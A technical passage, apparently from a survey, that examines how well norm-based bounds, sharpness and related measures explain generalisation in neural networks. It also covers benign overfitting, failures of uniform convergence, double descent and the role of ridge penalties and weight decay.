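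*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) objects that these scores test one fixed formula for combining sharpness and norm. It treats the two as a pair of coordinates instead. An earlier result gives some reason to expect the norm to add information. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur and colleagues found that it helped sharpness to separate networks trained on true labels from networks trained on random ones, though this is easier than ranking networks that have all learned the true labels.

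### Averages that hide failures

A measure with a correlation of 0.373 could be right about 69% of the time in every setting, or always right in about 69% of settings and always wrong in the rest. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that this difference matters because a theory should hold throughout the range of cases it is meant to explain.

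The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different learning rates, widths, depths and training set sizes. Each comparison was between two settings that differed in one respect, such as a depth of 2 against a depth of 3. Ten runs per setting gave 100 pairs of networks per comparison, and the researchers discarded differences in the generalisation gap that were too small to distinguish from random variation. They tested 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs across all comparisons.

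For every one of the 24 measures, there was at least one comparison in which it predicted the wrong direction for all the pairs. This is a severe standard, since a single bad comparison among thousands is enough to fail. On SVHN alone, some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the comparisons. Dziugaite and colleagues treat the worst case as a way of finding out where a measure breaks down, and the results varied with what had changed:

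- Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. But some bounds based on Frobenius norms rose with the size of the training set, mainly in shallow, narrow networks.
- Many measures failed in most of the comparisons between depths.
- Width hardly affected the gap. Of 4,000 comparisons, only 328 had differences large enough to use, and every measure failed almost completely in at least one of them.
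- For changes in the learning rate, norm-based measures did better than the others.

The path norm did well on average in both studies and spectral measures did badly, but their results differed when only depth varied. Jiang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.934 for the path norm, whereas Dziugaite and colleagues found that no measure did much better than chance on CIFAR-10. Most of the networks in the earlier study used dropout and those in the later one did not, so a measure's success can depend on which networks are compared. The later study did not vary weight decay.

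### Bounds that grow with more data

More training data normally lowers the test error, but it does not necessarily lower a norm bound. Although the bound has a factor of 1/√n, the norms in its numerator come from the trained network and can also depend on n.

Nagarajan and Kolter measured this on MNIST in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019). They trained fully connected networks with five layers of 1,024 units, using one example per step, until the networks classified 99% of the training examples with a margin of at least 10. Fixing the margin made it possible to compare networks trained on different amounts of data. The table shows how each quantity changed with the training set size n, and the change this implies for a training set 16 times as large.

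| Quantity | Growth with n | Effect of 16 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^(−0.43) | divided by 3.3 |
| Distance from the initial weights | at least n^0.4 | multiplied by at least 3 |
| Product of spectral norms | about n | multiplied by about 16 |
| Spectral-norm bounds | at least n^0.68 | multiplied by at least 6.6 |

With 16 times the data, the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro become 4 times larger, because the factor 1/√n divides them by 4 but the product of norms multiplies them by 16. A bound based on the number of weights would have fallen, since that number stays the same.

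Nagarajan and Kolter found that the bounds still grew as n^0.48 when they used a larger margin γ, set to the median margin, which itself grew only as n^0.2. This choice also counted half the training examples as errors. They then tested whether the norms grew because cross-entropy rewards ever larger weights. With the squared loss, which the network can minimise with finite weights, the distance from the initial weights still grew as n^0.35 and the product of spectral norms as about n^0.3.

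A better centre for the norm ball would not help either. Two networks with the same initial weights, trained on different samples, ended up further apart as n grew, so any ball containing both must also grow. Despite this distance, networks on the straight line between them had the same test error as the two endpoints.

The bounds depend heavily on batch size. With 32 examples per step, they fell as n^(−0.23), where n is the number of training examples, while the test error fell as n^(−0.44). Using 16 times the data therefore divides the bounds by only 1.9, but the error by 3.4. At a fixed 16,384 training examples, smaller batches slightly lowered the test error but raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that the extra noise in small batches moves the weights further without harming the predictions. The bounds also depend on depth. In a network with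 one very wide hidden layer, they were almost constant, falling as n^(−0.066).

These networks were trained without weight decay, and a fixed λ would eventually stop the growth. As in ridge regression, the penalised loss at the global minimum can't exceed the loss with all weights at zero, which is about 2.30 for ten classes. With λ = 0.0005, the norm therefore can't exceed 96, however large n is. But in a five-layer network, that still allows a product of norms above 100 million, so weight decay would cap the growth of the bound without making it informative.

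### Similar test errors, different path norms

The path norm did best of the norms in these comparisons, and rescaling hidden units does not change it. Zhang and Louis therefore tested it first in their study of fragile measures. They trained a ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 examples from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, changing only the optimiser or the learning rate.

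| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | starts near 10⁵ and falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | is near 0.1, with falls and rises |
| Adam | 0.001 | starts at 10⁵ to 10⁶ and falls by four orders of magnitude |

The test error barely differed between the three. If a smaller path norm explained better generalisation, the networks in the second row should have generalised far better than the others at small n.

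Noisy labels should be an easier test, because a network has to memorise them and its test error rises. As Zhang and Louis corrupted more of the labels, the path norm rose with SGD at a learning rate of 0.1 but fell at 0.001. Under Adam, a tenfold change in the learning rate also reversed the trend. Results from a single learning rate could therefore have suggested that harder data lead to either larger or smaller path norms.

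The norm can also keep changing after the network classifies every training example correctly. With a learning rate of 0.01 for both optimisers, the path norm then slowly declined under SGD but continued to rise under Adam. The test error stayed at a similar level in both cases.

Zhang and Louis took pairs of runs whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point and computed the typical ratio between the two values of each measure. The ratio was about 2.4 for the parameter norm, 2.9 for the path norm and 4.1 for the distance from the initial weights. Products over layers varied far more. The product of spectral norms typically differed by a factor of about 38 in a fairly shallow network on CIFAR-10, and by a factor of about 10²³ in a ResNet-50. Some of this variation may come from changes of scale that normalisation layers cancel. The number of weights had a perfect score because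 it is the same in every run of a given architecture, which shows that stability alone doesn't make a measure useful.

Zhang and Louis suggest an explanation from linear regression, where different training methods can favour solutions that are small in different norms. The l₁.₅ norm of the learned weights keeps changing in one direction as n grows if training favours a small l₂ norm, but levels off if training favours a small l₁.₅ norm. So how a norm depends on n can change with the optimiser even when the data and the model stay the same. This explanation is a conjecture for deep networks.

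### How much the failures prove

An upper bound can be true without ranking networks correctly. If two networks have generalisation gaps of 5% and 8% and bounds of 300% and 200%, both bounds hold, but the network with the smaller gap has the larger bound. These studies therefore don't refute any theorem. But a vacuous bound gives no guarantee, so it could still be useful only if it helped identify what makes some networks generalise better than others, and a bound that ranks them in the wrong order doesn't do that.

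A correlation of either sign is also weak evidence about whether small weights help or harm generalisation. Dropout may enlarge the weights while reducing the gap in some other way, and a smaller norm might still help at any fixed dropout rate. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate the problem with support vector machines. When the classes lie close together, a support vector machine needs large weights, and a valid bound on its error grows with their norm. But the large norm is a result of the difficult data, and shrinking the weights after training does not correct any mistakes.

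One could instead add the measure to the loss as a penalty and see whether the generalisation gap shrinks. But Jiang and colleagues point out that the penalty may make training harder, and that it may bring no improvement because training already kept the measure small without it.

Some researchers think it is good for a measure to be sensitive to the optimiser, since optimisers affect which function a network learns. Zhang and Louis accept that a measure should respond when the function changes, but they object to large changes in the measure while the test error stays the same. This is a fair standard for any measure meant to explain test error, although two networks with the same test error may still make different mistakes.

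A more serious limitation is that most of these networks are small image classifiers, and results can change even within that group. *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues, 2021) tested measures computed from the weights on a public collection of trained image networks. Several measures had rank correlations above 0.9 with test accuracy when the networks differed only in layer width, but no measure exceeded 0.5 when the types of layer differed. In a further 6,720 training configurations, with different widths, learning rates, optimisers and values of λ, the Frobenius and spectral norms consistently did worse than effective rank. Networks trained with Adam on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher test accuracy when their effective rank was higher, which fits poorly with the idea that low rank is what makes networks generalise.

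### Tests on language models

For image classifiers with almost no training error, the generalisation gap and the test error are nearly the same. Language models usually have substantial training error, so a model with a larger gap can still have a lower test error. For example, a model with a training error of 10% and a gap of 5% has a test error of 15%, while one with a training error of 4% and a gap of 8% has a test error of 12%.

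In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) trained 360 transformers to translate German into English, using 160,000 to 2.56 million sentence pairs and various widths, depths and learning rates. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Over the course of training, norm-based measures generally tracked the gap between training and test scores well, but they often predicted the opposite of the actual trend in test quality. When the amount of data varied, dividing the norms by √n, as the bounds do, greatly improved their predictions.

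So norms predicted the gap better here than in the image studies, but a practitioner who chose the model with the smallest norm would often have chosen a bad translator. Measures based on the shape of the distribution of singular values predicted quality better. Yang and colleagues also compared 51 pretrained models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. The shape measures again did better than norms, though none did especially well. The researchers assumed that the larger model in each family was better, so this test partly measured how well each quantity tracks size.

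Other tests on text also give mixed results. *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns* (2022) reports that Frobenius and path norms ranked models reasonably well when the models had memorised individual examples, but poorly when they had learned misleading shortcuts. It omits the path norm for transformers because there was no established way to compute it. *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance* (2022) tested products of spectral and Frobenius norms as predictors of generalisation to data from a different source than the training set. For its convolutional networks and RoBERTa language models, the correlations were often negative or zero.

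Sharpness's success at predicting generalisation on images also does not carry over reliably to language models. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) trained GPT-2 models on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, with different learning rates, batch sizes and strengths of weight decay. Under AdamW, ordinary sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the generalisation gap, meaning that sharper models tended to have smaller gaps.

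*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* offers a smaller but more direct comparison. It removed weight decay from billion-parameter models in four cases, and the parameter norm rose every time. In the single-pass runs described earlier, this made neither the autoregressive nor the diffusion model worse. In 96 passes over one billion tokens, it made the autoregressive model much worse, but the diffusion model only slightly worse by the end of training. The same change in the norm therefore had very different effects, depending on how often the model saw its data and what it had to predict.

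Even validation loss is an imperfect standard for language models. Han and colleagues pretrained models that differed only in λ, then trained them further on specific tasks. The λ with the lowest pretraining loss did not always give the best results on those tasks, and some models with nearly equal pretraining losses performed differently. A measure that ranked the pretrained models perfectly by loss might therefore not identify the best one for a given task.

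## When models fit noise exactly and still predict well

A trained network's norm can grow with the amount of data while its test error falls. Linear regression shows the same conflict and is simple enough to calculate. The model needs more weights than training examples so that it can fit every label exactly, including the noise. Some models that do this predict almost as well as the true function, although the degree-9 polynomial, which also fitted every label, overfitted badly.

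### The smallest weights that fit the data

With more weights than examples, infinitely many weight vectors usually fit the data exactly. The minimum-norm interpolator is the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. The ridge regression solution approaches it as λ goes to zero, and gradient descent converges to it without any penalty if the weights start at zero.

To see why, note that the gradient of the squared error is always a combination of the training inputs. Weights that start at zero therefore keep the form w = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ. Suppose such a w fits all the labels, and let w + v be any other weight vector that fits them. Then v·xᵢ = 0 for every training input, so v is perpendicular to w and

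‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖²

So every other solution has a larger norm than w. If K is the matrix of inner products xᵢ·xⱼ, the coefficients are α = K⁻¹y and the squared norm of w is yᵀK⁻¹y.

Suppose a linear model is trained on one example, with input (3, 4) and label 5. If its weights start at zero, gradient descent moves them along (3, 4) to (0.6, 0.8), which has norm 1. If they start at (4, −3), which is perpendicular to the input, they end at (4.6, −2.2), which has norm 5.1. Without weight decay, training never changes the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to the input, as Belkin, Ma and Mandal note in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (2018). Weight decay would remove that part, as Krogh and Hertz proved for linear networks.

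### How weak features absorb the noise

In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when the minimum-norm interpolator predicts almost as well as the best linear predictor despite fitting the noise.

Suppose the label is x₁ plus noise, where x₁ and the noise both have variance 1. No predictor can have an expected squared error below 1. The input also contains a million weak features unrelated to the label. Each has a standard deviation of 0.01, so their variances add up to 100. There are 10,000 training examples.

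The weak parts of two different training inputs are nearly perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about 100. K is therefore close to the matrix for the strong feature alone plus 100 times the identity, the matrix that ridge regression on that feature would use with λ = 100. (In this section λ multiplies ‖w‖² in a loss summed over the training examples, as in the two-weight ridge example.) The weak features act like a penalty on the strong feature's weight, which is 10,000/10,100, or about 0.99. The training errors left by the strong feature alone are almost pure noise.

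The weak features have to fit that noise. If rᵢ is the remaining error on example i, their weights are approximately the sum of (rᵢ/100) times the weak part of xᵢ. On training example i, its own term contributes rᵢ·100/100 = rᵢ, which removes the error. A new input has no such term, and each training example contributes only a random amount of about 0.001 to its prediction. The 10,000 contributions add up to about 0.1, which raises the squared error by about 0.01, to near 1.01, even though the model has memorised noise of variance 1.

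The expected error depends strongly on the number of weak features. With 20,000 of them sharing the same total variance, the error would be about 2, and it grows without limit as their number falls towards 10,000.

For the general result, let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions. After setting aside the k strongest directions, define the effective number of weak ones as

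m = (Σ_{i>k} vᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} vᵢ²

If the weak directions all have equal variance, m is their actual number, and it is smaller if a few of them dominate. Bartlett and colleagues choose k as the smallest number for which the remaining variance adds up to at least a constant times n times the largest remaining variance. Up to constant factors, noise of variance σ² then raises the expected error by

σ²·(k/n + n/m)

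In the example k = 1 and m = 1,000,000, so this is 0.0001 + 0.01.

Overfitting is benign, meaning the extra error vanishes as n grows, if there are few strong directions compared with n and effectively far more weak ones than n. The total variance divided by the variance in the strongest direction must also be small compared with n. Otherwise the implicit penalty from the weak directions shrinks the true signal too much.

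These requirements are hard to meet together, because many weak directions tend to have a large total variance. If the kth variance is 1/k², the directions after the kth count as only about k directions of equal variance, so their effective number doesn't far exceed the number of examples, n, until k is comparable to n. For an infinite-dimensional input with fixed variances, benign overfitting needs the variances to decay at a rate close to 1/k, only just fast enough for their total to be finite, as 1/(k·log²(k + 1)) does.

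Benign overfitting occurs under a wider range of conditions when the number of dimensions is finite. Bartlett and colleagues consider variances that fall exponentially and add the same small variance ε to each of p directions. With n training examples, overfitting is then benign if p grows faster than n and the total added variance, εp, is small compared with n but not exponentially small. If εp were exponentially small, about n of the original directions would have variances larger than ε, and they could not absorb the noise without harming predictions.

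### A norm that grows with the noise

Hiding the noise takes large weights. In the example, the weights of the weak features have a squared norm of about nσ²/a, where a = 100 is the total variance of those features. This gives a norm of 10, compared with 1 for the true weights, and quadrupling the data doubles it. The norms of the inputs are about √a, so the complexity bound for linear models is

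BX/√n ≈ √(nσ²/a)·√a/√n = σ

This does not shrink with n, whatever the value of a.

An interpolator has zero training error, but its expected error on new data is at least the noise level, σ², so a bound on the generalisation gap should not shrink to zero here. The theoretical problem is to find a bound that approaches σ² rather than a multiple of it. Belkin and colleagues make the same point about classification. If 40% of the labels are wrong in a way that nobody can predict, a useful bound on the error of an interpolating two-class classifier has to lie between 40% and 50%, so a proof that loses a factor of 2 is of no use.

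They also proved that for smooth kernels such as the Gaussian, the norm needed to fit noisy labels rises nearly exponentially with the amount of data, much faster than in this example. Most norm bounds for kernels depend on a power of the norm, so they diverge as the dataset grows. Yet on six real and two synthetic datasets, kernel models that fitted the training data exactly or almost exactly predicted well, even after the researchers had corrupted many of the labels. Stopping training early helped only a little.

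The ease of fitting noise did not predict test performance either. A Laplacian kernel, which is not smooth, took about twice as many passes to fit random labels as to fit the original ones. A Gaussian kernel needed far more computation to fit the random labels, yet the two kernels performed similarly on test data. Belkin and colleagues argue for a theory that does not depend on norm bounds. As a precedent, they point to the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example. The rule has no training error, and with enough data its test error is at most twice the lowest possible error.

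### A proof that uniform convergence can fail

A norm ball might be the wrong class of functions to bound. Gradient descent reaches only some of the functions in it, and a bound for those alone could be much smaller. But Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a linear classification problem, with no label noise, where even restricting the bound to those functions doesn't help.

1. Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates. The signal is 2yu, where y = ±1 is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise is Gaussian, has nothing to do with the label and has a squared length of about 32.
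2. The weights start at zero. Training takes one gradient step of size 1 that raises y(w·x) for every example, so the final weights are w = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.
3. On a new input, the signal contributes 4 to the margin y(w·x). The noise contributes a random amount of about 32√(n/D).
4. On a training input, the noise contributes a further 32, because w contains that example's own noise.
5. Now make a mirrored copy of the training set by reversing the sign of every noise coordinate, while leaving the signals and labels alone. The 32 becomes −32, so the margins are about −28 and the classifier gets every mirrored example wrong.

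With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the random amount in step 3 is typically about 1, and the signal is four times as large. The classifier errs on a new input only if the random amount outweighs the signal, which happens about once in 25,000 cases.

The mirrored set is artificial, but because Gaussian noise is symmetric, it is as likely to be drawn as the original. Uniform convergence must hold for all the classifiers in the class at once, on all training sets except a fraction δ. If δ is a quarter, the excluded sets and their mirror images together make up at most half of all possible sets. For any set in the other half, the bound must cover both the set and its mirror image. The classifier trained on such a set has an error of 100% on the mirror image, while its population error is close to zero. The uniform gap is therefore close to 1, even though the class contains only classifiers that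 training produces and that predict well.

The ordinary norm bound also fails here. The weights have norm B = 6√n, the inputs have norm X ≈ √32 and the training margins are γ ≈ 36, so the complexity term 2BX/(γ√n) is about 1.9 for every n.

Nagarajan and Kolter observed similar behaviour in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label, the network misclassified all of the moved points. The network's test error still fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training points. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a simple boundary with many tiny fluctuations around the training data, which hardly affect predictions on new inputs but make uniform bounds large.

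The proof applies only to bounds that control the gap between training error and population error in both directions. On the mirrored set, the error is far above the population error, whereas overfitting makes the training error too low. The proof would not apply to a bound that controlled only the gap caused by overfitting, but existing techniques control both directions.

The other limit concerns weight decay directly. Nagarajan and Kolter state that uniform convergence may still work if gradient descent runs with explicit regularisation. In their linear example, however, a squared-norm penalty would change very little. The matrix K is approximately 32 times the identity plus (4/n)yyᵀ, so Ky ≈ 36y. Ridge regression then gives the coefficients

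α = (K + λI)⁻¹y ≈ y/(36 + λ)

The weights again point along Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ for every λ. The penalty shortens them but leaves the decisions almost unchanged, including the wrong ones on the mirrored set. To avoid the problem, a penalty would have to treat signal and noise differently, for example by favouring weights on few coordinates. Neither the theorem nor this calculation settles whether weight decay restores uniform convergence in deep networks.

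### Bounding only the functions that fit

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro replied in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020), using a regression problem with strong and weak features, much like the one above. They confirmed that a two-sided bound over the norm ball cannot show any learning, and that no choice of class makes such a bound approach the noise level. But they proved that it is enough to bound the population error of only the functions in the ball that fit the training data exactly.

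The example with a million weak features shows why this works. Any other interpolator differs from the minimum-norm one by a vector v that is perpendicular to all the training inputs. Changing the strong feature's weight alone would spoil the fit, so v must also include much larger changes to the weak weights. At most about 1% of ‖v‖² can therefore lie along the strong feature. If an interpolator's norm is 10% above the minimum, then ‖v‖² is about 21 and the expected error rises by at most about 0.21. So every interpolator in the ball of that radius has an expected error of at most about 1.22. The ball also contains weight vectors that don't interpolate, including one that ignores the weak features and predicts 10x₁, with an expected error of 82.

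*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extends this approach to any norm, for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. The proof splits the directions of the inputs into a few strong ones and the many weak ones. With the Euclidean norm, it then takes two steps. The first shows that a ball of radius

B = ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/a)

almost certainly contains an interpolator, and hence the smallest one. Here w* stands for the true weights and a for the total variance of the weak directions. The second step shows that no interpolator in this ball has an expected error much above B²a/n. Putting the two together gives the bound

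(σ + ‖w*‖·√(a/n))²

apart from factors that approach 1 when n and the effective number of weak directions are large enough. In the example B = 11 and the bound is 1.21, compared with an actual error of 1.01. As a/n goes to zero, the bound approaches the noise level σ², which the ordinary bound could not do.

The norm can therefore still explain why interpolation can work in linear regression, but a small norm alone is not enough. The class now depends on the training data, because its members must fit that data, and the bound depends on how the variance of the inputs is spread over directions.

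### Limits on what any bound can tell

A better formula cannot always make up for missing information about the inputs. *Failures of Model-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Least-Norm Interpolation* (Bartlett and Long, 2020) considers bounds that depend only on the learned function, the number of examples and the failure probability. It proves that, under a mild condition, every valid bound of this kind is sometimes far too loose for the minimum-norm interpolator. In those cases, the bound stays above a positive constant while the true excess error goes to zero.

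Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove a broader result for classification in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*. They call a setting overparameterised if there are too few examples to learn every target in the class. They show that no bound in such a setting can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the population error for every learning algorithm and every data source.

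Any bound that uses only the training set and the learned function must be high for some function that makes no errors. An algorithm could choose, from the functions that fit the training set perfectly, the one with the lowest bound. For some target, this algorithm must predict badly, so the bound on its choice must be high. The target also fits the training set perfectly, so its bound is at least as high. A different algorithm that output the target would predict perfectly, but its bound would still be high.

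For a class of VC dimension d and a training set of at most d/2 examples, no formula of this type can reliably estimate the population error to within about 1/8. Any such formula fails for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and data source. Even a bound that depends on the algorithm cannot be tight on every data source if the algorithm learns certain families of functions well.

Gastpar and colleagues consider their theorem to cover bounds based on spectral, Frobenius and path norms, though they acknowledge that others may disagree. They recommend bounds for specific combinations of algorithm and data. The results on benign overfitting are of this kind, since they assume a particular pattern of variances. The theorem also does not rule out bounds that are useful in favourable cases and loose otherwise, like the margin bound for linear classifiers.

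### Ridge regression and double descent

The number of weights relative to the number of examples matters even when no features are weak. As features are added, the test error of unpenalised regression often rises to a peak where the number of features equals the number of examples, then falls again, a pattern called double descent. It also appears when the number of features is fixed and the amount of data grows, so more data can make predictions worse.

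The table shows a case that *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also plots. There are 500 independent features of variance 1, the true weights have a squared norm of 10, and the noise has variance 1. The entries follow from standard large-sample formulas, and the error is the expected squared error above the noise level.

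| n | Error, λ = 0 | Squared norm, λ = 0 | Error, λ = 50 | Squared norm, λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.25 | 2.25 | 8.22 | 1.78 |
| 250 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 5.74 | 4.26 |
| 450 | 10.0 | 18.0 | 3.16 | 6.84 |
| 500 | unbounded | unbounded | 2.70 | 7.30 |
| 550 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 2.32 | 7.68 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 11.0 | 0.84 | 9.16 |

At n = 500, only one weight vector fits the data, so there is no smaller solution to choose. The training inputs barely vary in some directions, and fitting the noise there requires very large weights. With fewer examples, there are many solutions to choose from, and with more, the model no longer has to fit all the noise.

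A penalty of λ = 50 removes the peak. This is the best value for every n in the table. In general, for d such features, it is

λ = dσ²/‖w*‖²

which is also the penalty that comes from a Gaussian prior with the same average squared weight as w*. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) that, for regression problems of this type, the error under the best penalty never rises as the data or the model grow. They saw similar effects in experiments with neural networks. The result holds only for a well-chosen λ.

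This strongly supports the idea that limiting the weights prevents overfitting, at least in linear regression. But smaller weights are not always better. In the last two columns, the error falls as the norm rises. With the best penalty, the error equals ‖w*‖² minus the squared norm of the learned weights. More data let the model recover more of the true weights, which increases the norm and improves the predictions.

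Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) showed in *Multiple Descent* that the error curve of linear regression can be given any number of peaks by choosing the distributions of the added features. While there are fewer features than examples, adding another never lowers the error caused by noise. Once there are more features than examples, a new feature can lower or raise the error, depending on its distribution.

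### Test error plotted against the norm

If the number of weights is a poor measure of capacity, perhaps the error curve looks simpler when plotted against the norm. Wang and colleagues derived this curve for linear regression and for random-feature models, which are two-layer networks in which only the output weights are trained, and concluded that double descent disappears.

In the random-feature models, the training set is fixed and the number of features grows. Beyond the peak, the norm and the error fall together along a nearly straight line as the model grows. This is what we would expect if the norm limits what a model can learn, although the improvement looks surprising when plotted against model size. Below the peak, the error first falls and then rises as the norm grows, as in the classical account of overfitting.

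Still, the curve has two branches, so the norm does not determine the error. In the random-feature models, the larger of two models with the same norm has the lower error. But in the table above, where the number of examples varies instead, a model with more weights than examples has a higher error than one with the same norm and fewer weights than examples. For unpenalised models with a squared norm of 18, the errors are 10 and 8 respectively.

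Wang and colleagues prefer the norm to the effective degrees of freedom, which still show double descent and don't depend on the labels, but they do not claim that the norm is the best measure of capacity. For random-feature models with a penalty, they found that the error can rise or fall as the norm grows, depending on how model size and the penalty change with n.

### When the best penalty is zero or negative

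If weak features already act as a penalty, adding another may penalise the weights too heavily. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez showed in 2020, using simulations and real data with many features, that the best ridge penalty can be zero or even negative. This happens when the directions in which the inputs vary most also predict the label well.

We can see this by changing the true weight of x₁ in the example with a million weak features. The weak features act as an implicit penalty of 100, which shrinks the learned weight of x₁ by about 1%. If the true weight is 1, this shrinkage hardly matters, and an added penalty helps by reducing the noise that the weak features carry into new predictions, so the best λ is about 220. If the true weight is 10, the error added by shrinking the signal further offsets the benefit of reducing the noise, and the best λ is close to zero.

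With a true weight of 20, the implicit penalty is already too strong. The best λ is then about −30. This negative penalty rewards large weights, which cancels part of the implicit penalty and lowers the expected error above the noise level from 0.049 to 0.040. So a linear model that does best without weight decay may still predict well because the weak directions in its inputs regularise it.

### Gradient descent with weight decay in deep networks

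The results so far give precise guarantees for linear regression. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) study the harder case of deep residual networks trained with the squared loss. They track the error during training rather than bounding the complexity of a norm ball.

One analysis divides the input space into cells, each containing one training example. The distance between the network and the true function then has three sources: the training labels may represent their cells badly, the network may not fit those labels, and its predictions may vary within a cell. Weight decay acts on the variation within cells. Each training step multiplies a bound on this variation by 1 − 2ηλ, apart from some remaining terms. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a weight decay coefficient λ of 0.0005, the shrinking part of the bound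 falls to 37% of its initial value in 10,000 steps. This could explain grokking, in which the network fits its training labels early but takes much longer to become smooth between the training examples.

This is not a general guarantee of low test error. The theorem requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. It also assumes that weights fitting the data exactly form a barrier between the starting point and the region of very small weights, so that the shrinking weights must pass close to a perfect fit. The guarantee holds only while training stays near that barrier. One remaining term depends on how far the layers are from scaling in proportion to a power of their weights and inputs, and it does not vanish with more training.

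The bound also handles noisy labels poorly. It uses each training label to stand in for the true function throughout its cell, much as the nearest-neighbour rule does. Noise of variance σ² in each of d outputs therefore adds at least 6σ²d to the bound, however many examples there are. In the linear example, the noise actually contributed about 0.01σ². The theory therefore cannot explain benign overfitting, and Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin describe its conclusions as qualitative mechanisms rather than precise predictions for a given task or architecture.
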